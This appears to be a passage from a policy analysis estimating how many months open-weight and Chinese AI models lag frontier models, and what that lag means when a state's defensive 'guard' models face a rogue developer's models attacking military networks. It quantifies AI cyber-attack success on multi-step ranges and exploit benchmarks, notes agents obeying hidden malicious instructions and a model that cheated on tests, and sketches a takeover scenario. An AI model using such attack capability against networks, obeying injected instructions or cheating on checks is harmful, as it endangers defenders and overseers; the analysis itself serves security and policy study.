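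If the guard runs only B's public models while A's chief executive uses A's private one, the formula for the guard's lag becomes *L* + *h*<sub>A</sub>, because B's unreleased model doesn't help soldiers who can't use it. The state could reduce that lag by writing into the contract that the guard gets B's best model as soon as B's own staff do.

Finding out *h*<sub>A</sub> is harder. AISI and METR both tested Anthropic's newest models before their release in November, so a government can learn about a jump in ability before the public does. But the developer decides what to hand over. When METR received an early version of Model 3, Anthropic's staff were already using Model 4. That early version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic later sold.

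## How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

If the guard wants a model that no developer can withdraw, it needs an open-weight one. The strongest open-weight models and the strongest Chinese models are now mostly the same models, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the gap between China and the United States. Researchers mostly measure it using DeepSeek's models, Z.ai's GLM series and Moonshot AI's Kimi series.

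### Closed Chinese models and open Western ones

Chinese developers also sell closed models, but these haven't been clearly better than the open ones. In Epoch AI's (2026) mid-year ECI scores, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Alibaba has since kept its larger Qwen 4 closed too, though users seem to have liked it less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

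Western developers have also released open-weight models, and one of them briefly matched the leader. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In the same data, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2, a French model, scored within a point of that month's GPT-4o. More recent Western releases have trailed by more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored nine points lower than GPT-5, which came out two days later.

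A state that has not signed up has no such preference, but a US government that refused to run Chinese models would have to choose among Western ones, and its lag would probably be longer than most of the estimates below. It would lose less if it only needed small models. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Mini, from the US company Thinking Machines, tied with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Both scored 20, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

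The developer's nationality makes little difference to the other estimates. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

### Three, four or six months

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with its capabilities index. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch AI rounds to three. From January to May 2026, the average was four months. That is well inside the earlier interval, so the two figures don't establish that the lag grew.

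For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI found the open-weight model with the highest score as of each day, then the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date. To test for significance, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples.

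This rule favors the trailing model, because a model that loses 94 times out of 100 still counts as equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The score gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. It averaged 8 ECI points in 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If five points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when the index began, the leader could complete tasks about three times as long as those the trailing models could.

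A single score can support two different estimates of a model's lag. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. Its lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Tests that developers can see

Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the gap may be too low, because leading companies hold back some of their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't download. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The developer may also have trained the model on tasks very similar to the public ones without copying them.

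The comparison of 17 benchmarks separated nine public tests from eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to pass each threshold after a closed model first had. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them about 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

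Across about 110 such gaps, the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both kinds of test. The public and private sets share no benchmarks, so finding the same trend in both is some evidence that it is real.

The difference between public and private tests may have causes other than training to the test. All three of the comparison's reasoning benchmarks were private, so open-weight models might just be worse at reasoning. The private tests also aren't completely secret, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which could have helped its models reach a given score earlier and made the gap look larger.

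Poor hosting may also make open-weight models appear further behind than they are, mostly on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside companies that promise not to store the data. If a company sets a model up badly, its scores fall, and the tester may not notice. A state with its own computers and competent engineers would avoid this problem, so its true lag could be shorter than private tests suggest.

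*GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* describes a similar pattern in Z.ai's June 2026 model, which did worse the harder a benchmark was to target. On WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, it ranked first among open-weight models but sixteenth overall, behind several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### CAISI's item response model

The largest disagreement over a single model concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. When CAISI tested it in April 2026, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

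Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses an item response model. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

A model one unit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. The formula is the ECI's without the slope, so it assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

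CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

The single rating conceals very uneven results:

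| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
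| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at most three points below GPT-5.5 on three contest mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6 on all three. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, and by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2.

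The mathematics tests may be too easy to show a gap that still exists. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and the other model 96%. Those scores equal odds of 99 to 1 and 24 to 1 of solving a problem, so GPT-5.5's odds were about four times as good. The scores on ARC-AGI-2 give nearly the same ratio. But SMT 2025 has only 58 problems, so the three-point difference is fewer than two problems and could be entirely due to luck.

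Secret test questions can't be the only reason for the wide gaps, because the hacking test is public. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a sample of the tasks, but GLM-5.2, which it tested later, also trailed GPT-5.5 by 31 points. Open-weight models seem weaker at long tasks with many steps, whether or not their developers could have seen the questions.

The results also don't fit the formula perfectly. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which should give it about three times the odds of solving each task, yet Opus did worse in mathematics. If the guard's work resembled the tasks in PortBench, an eight-month estimate based partly on mathematics might be too short.

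### CAISI's other assessments

The same unevenness appeared the year before. In CAISI's (2025) tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

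The fall from eight months to six may not reflect progress, because the two figures aren't fully comparable. The results for GLM-5.2 include no score on ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest tests. On PortBench, a private test, the difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model, which scored 44%, was within the margin of error, so two months of Chinese releases brought no measurable improvement there.

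None of these ratings measures how easily an attacker could turn the model against its user, which matters a great deal if the model is acting as a guard. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. GLM-5.2 did much better and resisted every published attack CAISI tried, but it failed sooner than closed US models when CAISI developed new attacks.

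### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies looking good. When CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

Several features of CAISI's work partly address the suspicion of bias. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers from the downloaded weights and reproduced the developers' GPQA Diamond scores to check its setup, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap it found. Most of its tests are public, and it reported the results that favoured DeepSeek, including the lower cost. But outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and which contributes to the gap.

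Another objection concerns CAISI's test settings. Its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and it averages ARC-AGI-2 results by a different rule from ARC Prize's official one. These differences affect the absolute scores more than the lag, because CAISI treats all the models alike. The token limit is harder to dismiss, because CAISI gave each model the same budget per task, which puts a cheap model that needs many tokens at a disadvantage. Someone using DeepSeek's model as a counterweight could afford to let it run for longer at DeepSeek's prices.

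Small choices in how tests are run can also affect scores more than the differences between models do. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, a drop larger than its gap with GPT-5.5 on any of those tests.

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Ordinary customers can't buy those versions, so the measured US lead is larger than the one they would see. The comparison still suits the hypothetical, because A's chief executive could easily remove A's safeguards.

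CAISI gave five fields equal weight in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it had given mathematics half the weight, the model would have looked closer to the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) criticizes another index on the grounds that nobody should set such weights by hand, and the same criticism could be made of CAISI. But the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 17-benchmark comparison used different weights and many different tests and found a similar gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

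### Catch-up times by era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using any fixed set of tests, because each benchmark suits the models of its time and loses its value once developers have mastered it. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. Within an era, they set the best score on each test to 100 and average the results.

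In the first era, early scaling, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. No open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The second era began that September with o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

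Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is a strong claim to base on three eras, and six months is well over half of 8.5. However, their figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with that of CAISI, which used a quite different method and matched GLM-5.2 with the same OpenAI model.

A catch-up time is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader still is when it ends. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The guard would have a model as good as the one the army used in November, but the army might have upgraded twice since then.

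They acknowledge that their scores have the usual weakness of public tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their current set, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its daily work.

### One month behind or five

Estimates of how far a model trails the leading models vary most for Kimi K3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and none tested hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the latest frontier in hacking.

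scaling01 then measured the lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. There was no official ECI score yet, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the results available. That put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The indexes measure different things. Agentic work and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability. For a guard that mostly needs office work and routine code, everyday usefulness might be the better guide.

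The same index gives short lags for earlier models too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to date when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 2.2 months, while CAISI estimated eight, and GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months, while CAISI estimated six. The index also shows the lag peaking at almost ten months in December 2024 and then shrinking, whereas the 17-benchmark comparison shows it growing from January 2025.

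Artificial Analysis also revises its tests, which can change a score by more than a new model does. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points in June 2026, but the unchanged model scores 39 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses a later version of the index.

*On Kimi K3*, a thezvi post, gives a median guess that the model is six months behind in aggregate, and puts the gap at four months or more. It notes that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol uses on similar tests. Its author also thinks each month of lag now represents more progress than before.

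### How long the guard would have to wait

All the lags given so far, apart from the catch-up times, measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A state that wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed model can only forecast that lag.

The two lags are equal if the follower reaches each level after the same delay. The forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has just made an unusually large advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161 and extrapolated the trends of Chinese developers. The trend for China as a whole reaches that score 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it after about 8.6 and 8.8 months, with ranges of several months around each estimate.

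Kimi K3 could be about five months behind, while the forecast wait for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview was nine to eleven months from April. Part of that wait had already passed when Kimi K3 appeared. The forecasts also assume that trends continue in a straight line, and they rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

### Rankings in late 2026

Chinese models looked close to the leaders in public rankings in the summer and autumn of 2026. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the score gap on LiveBench, a public benchmark, had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and 3% in September. These percentages don't measure how far behind the models were in time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4.

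The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and others have described China as apparently erasing the US lead in 2026. But it also reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after four US companies had released new models.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Tom's Hardware predicted that the lag might grow to nine months as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and found it harder to learn from US models' outputs. The article supports this prediction with a six-to-seven-month gap reported by Epoch AI, but that figure appears to come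 from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and so applies only to hacking.

The gap in scores was wide by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which dated from early September. The best open-weight model was therefore almost three months behind, if not more, even by the measure on which it usually compares best.

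A state could reasonably plan on a lag of about four months for work that resembles the public tests, such as fixing ordinary software. Six to ten months is a safer assumption for unfamiliar tasks. The table lists the main estimates, and the lags are backward-looking unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
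| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Open-weight models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
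| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on a preliminary ECI score, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Forecast time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview (forward-looking) | About 9–11 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
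| Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 4 months |

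## What a lag of several months does in a contest

Suppose the state has hired a developer B that trails A by four to ten months. The guard's commanders still need the probability that B's models would lose, such as the chance that A's models get into their network in one night. CAISI's ratings offer the simplest way to convert the lag into that probability, because they express the gap between two models as odds.

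### What 460 points are worth

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about eight months behind. A gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of success by 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

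The multiplier is the same for every task, but it changes the result much more on some tasks than on others:

| Follower's chance of solving the task | Leader's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.2% |

The difference in success rates is widest, at 58 percentage points, on tasks that the follower solves 21% of the time and the leader 79%. It almost disappears on easy tasks, so the follower could route the army's supplies about as well as the leader.

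CAISI gives each model the same tasks to do alone, whereas chess ratings come from games between players. CAISI's ratings therefore measure how much better the leader is at completing tasks when nobody is trying to stop it. They don't mean that GPT-5.5 would beat DeepSeek's model in 93% of head-to-head contests.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A break-in takes many steps, 32 of them on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". If each step must succeed, the chance of finishing is the chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

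Suppose the leader completes each step 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1. A follower with a fourteenth of those odds has odds of about 7 to 1, or an 87.5% chance per step. Then:

leader: 0.99<sup>32</sup> ≈ 72%

follower: 0.875<sup>32</sup> ≈ 1.4%

The leader's model succeeds at the whole attack about 50 times as often as the trailing developer's, although a buyer who watched both attempt one step might think them fairly similar.

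The result depends heavily on how hard the steps are. In the next table the follower always has a fourteenth of the leader's odds at each step:

| Leader's chance per step | Follower's chance per step | Leader finishes 32 steps | Follower finishes 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 97% | 64% |
| 99% | 87.5% | 72% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 57% | 19% | About 1 in 50 million |

So the effect of an eight-month lag depends on how hard the steps are for the leader. If the leader finds them very easy, the follower usually gets through too, but if the leader struggles, the follower has practically no chance.

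This calculation assumes that all the steps are equally difficult, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that nobody gets a second try. None of these assumptions is quite true. Real attacks tend to have a few hard steps among many easy ones. If the leader completes each of 31 steps 99.9% of the time and has an even chance at the last, it finishes 48% of its attacks and the follower finishes 4%. The follower is still far behind, but the leader's success rate is twelve times as high instead of fifty.

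Second tries help the follower even more. If a model gets two independent attempts at each step, the follower's chance per step rises from 87.5% to 98.4% and its chance of finishing rises from 1.4% to 60%. The leader nearly always finishes. Models can retry on AISI's ranges until their budget runs out. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used on an attempt, with no plateau, but extra tries only help a model that failed by chance.

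The 14-fold figure may also be wrong for hacking, since CAISI's rating averages five fields. On CAISI's own hacking test, the two models' odds of success differ by a factor of only about five. That is probably too low, because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the gap look smaller than it is on any one of them. With a fivefold gap, if the leader completes each step 99% of the time, the follower would complete each step 95% of the time and finish 19% of its attacks. The arithmetic therefore shows how a gap grows along a chain of steps better than it predicts a particular result.

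### Months converted into length of task

A lag also implies a gap in time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the leader's horizon doubles every *T* months, a follower that is *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2<sup>2</sup>, or four. When the leader can handle jobs that take a skilled person two days, the follower can handle jobs that take that person half a day.

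A doubling time of four months is close to what testers have measured. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data, or 4.0 if Claude Mythos Preview is included. For hacking tasks, AISI's own estimate was 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months in November 2025.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
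|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |

A shorter horizon also implies a lower chance of success on any given job. Suppose a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work. A model then completes a task four times as long as its horizon only one time in 16, because it has to get through four stretches in a row, each with a 50% chance of failure. So if the leader completes a job half the time, a follower with a quarter of the leader's horizon completes it about 6% of the time. The leader's odds of success are 15 times the follower's, close to the factor of 14 that CAISI's ratings imply for the same lag. The match is partly luck, because the two methods use different tests and the assumption about mistakes is crude.

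Horizon measurements have become unreliable for the best models. AISI's longest hacking task takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can't show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small budget, and says that without the limit success rates are so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

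AISI measures the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter horizon than METR's usual one. Its estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time were two months, a lag of eight months would mean a 16-fold difference in horizon. A state that knows B's lag precisely may therefore still be far off about how much the lag disadvantages B.

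### How far followers trail at hacking

Hacking is the contest with the most test results. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

The low end of that estimate comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's model matched one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a model that hadn't been at the frontier seven months before. We would expect a longer lag on long attacks because of the multiplication of steps. AISI considers the evidence from its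 cyber ranges weaker, though, because it has few of them and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the difference as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on narrow tests suggest. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's results on private tests also support that interpretation.

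A follower can lag less in hacking than it does overall. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. Which model leads can also depend on the task. Of the models CAISI compared, GPT-5.5 did best at set hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%, but Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% at building exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack).

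Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and testers' estimates of how far it lagged differed by a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. That estimate uses a hacking-only version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on exploits. The US government estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Some of the difference may come from the starting date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, which was six months before Epoch AI published in mid-October but only four months before GLM-5.3's release.

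Irregular, a private security firm, found a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular had first seen performance like GLM-5.3's in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about eight months earlier.

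In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws planted in open-source software. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it memorised in training. Closed models did this too. The guard's software is presumably secret, so no model would have memorised it, and both A's and B's models might do worse on it than on public code.

### None out of 41

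The July 2026 joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI shows that a moderate gap on one measure can be a much larger gap on another. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six and seven of ten.

Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models at building exploits, and the gap was wider when only full exploits counted. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and awards marks for each stage on the way to a full exploit. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 got 32.2% of the marks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Only the last stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, lets an attacker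 take over. The US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

As a model improves, a score with partial credit rises steadily, but the rate of complete success stays near zero until the model is reliable at every step, then climbs fast. In the 32-step example, a model that succeeds at each step 87.5% of the time finishes 1.4% of its attacks. At 95% per step it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. If the leader has passed the steep part of that curve and the follower hasn't reached it, the leader's model will usually finish an attack and the follower's rarely will, even though the follower is only a few months behind.

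Kimi K3 may occasionally be able to do it, even though it failed all 41 times. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about one time in 20. But even at 7%, Kimi K3's odds would be less than a twelfth of the leaders'.

The range results allow a rough check on the arithmetic. If every step is equally hard, a model that finishes all 32 steps 65% of the time must complete each step about 98.7% of the time, and Kimi K3, which finishes 10% of the time, must complete each about 93% of the time. The two models' odds of completing a step then differ by a factor of between five and six, well under the 14-fold gap from CAISI's general rating of a different Chinese model. The estimate for Kimi K3 depends on a single success in ten attempts, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Equally hard steps would also mean that Kimi K3 reached step 12 on average and the other model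 step 26. They got somewhat further, to 17 and 28.5, which suggests that the difficult steps come late.

Followers do cross such thresholds, sometimes quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

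Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued against releasing such models without safeguards, so it has some reason to stress what GLM-5.3 can do. Its success rates also aren't comparable with the joint assessment's, which used a different set-up and newer US models. Still, Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploits in July, and another Chinese open-weight model had produced dozens by September.

Even two versions of the same model can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges, including one that no model had previously solved.

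For the guard, B's lag means weeks or months in which A's models can do something that B's can't do at all. Attacking an already repaired flaw is different because it takes only a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A guard that is slow to update its software is therefore exposed to followers as well as the leader.

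### What the test networks leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for raising an alarm. It also gives the model a foothold inside the network at the start, and its designers made sure that a route to the end exists, which might not be true of a real network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

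It is hard to say which way this biases the measured gap. Defenders could widen the gap between two attackers, because the weaker one probably makes more failed attempts for them to notice. But strong passwords and isolated machines might stop both attackers, and the gap would then not matter.

For the hypothetical, the more serious omission is defence, which is the guard's main task. These tests measure only attack. A long chain of steps favours the defender even more than the five-step attack in the earlier example. If B's models can reduce A's success at each of 32 steps from 99% to 93%, A completes about one attack in ten instead of seven in ten. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, but its published lags for open-weight models come from tests without them, so they don't measure how much a defender loses by being four or seven months behind.

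### A strong attacker against a weaker defender

A few experiments have put models against one another. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the guard's situation. In it, Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the best models available, attacked several simulated networks. Some runs had no defender, and in others the defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model designed to run on an organisation's own computers.

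As an attacker, alias2-mini was hopeless. On one network it captured one of 27 flags, the hidden markers that prove a break-in, where Opus 4.6 captured 14. As a defender it did much better:

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines lost in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 lost in 4 h 45 min |
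| Two linked organisations | All lost, in about 48 hours over several sessions | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

The rows for 6 and 30 machines cover runs in which the defender controlled every machine. When it controlled only one, the attacker bypassed it, regardless of which model was defending. On these two networks, a much weaker model defended exactly as well as a model equal to the attacker. This is the best evidence so far that a defender can manage with less ability than the attacker.

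However, the defenders on the larger of the two won by blocking all traffic, so nobody could reach the servers. An army could not do that to its own network during a coup. The guard needs to keep A's models out while its drones still receive orders, which is harder than disconnecting everything.

The company network was more demanding, and the weaker defender achieved nothing measurable there. It detected the intruder in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But it left the passwords unchanged, and four hours in it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but overlooked the monitoring system, where the attacker found the new ones. Although it was equal to the attacker, it didn't save the network. It gained almost eight hours, compared with 34 minutes for the weaker model.

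If officials need six hours to disconnect A's data centres, as in the earlier example, the guard would hold out long enough with an equal model but fail more than an hour too soon with the weak one.

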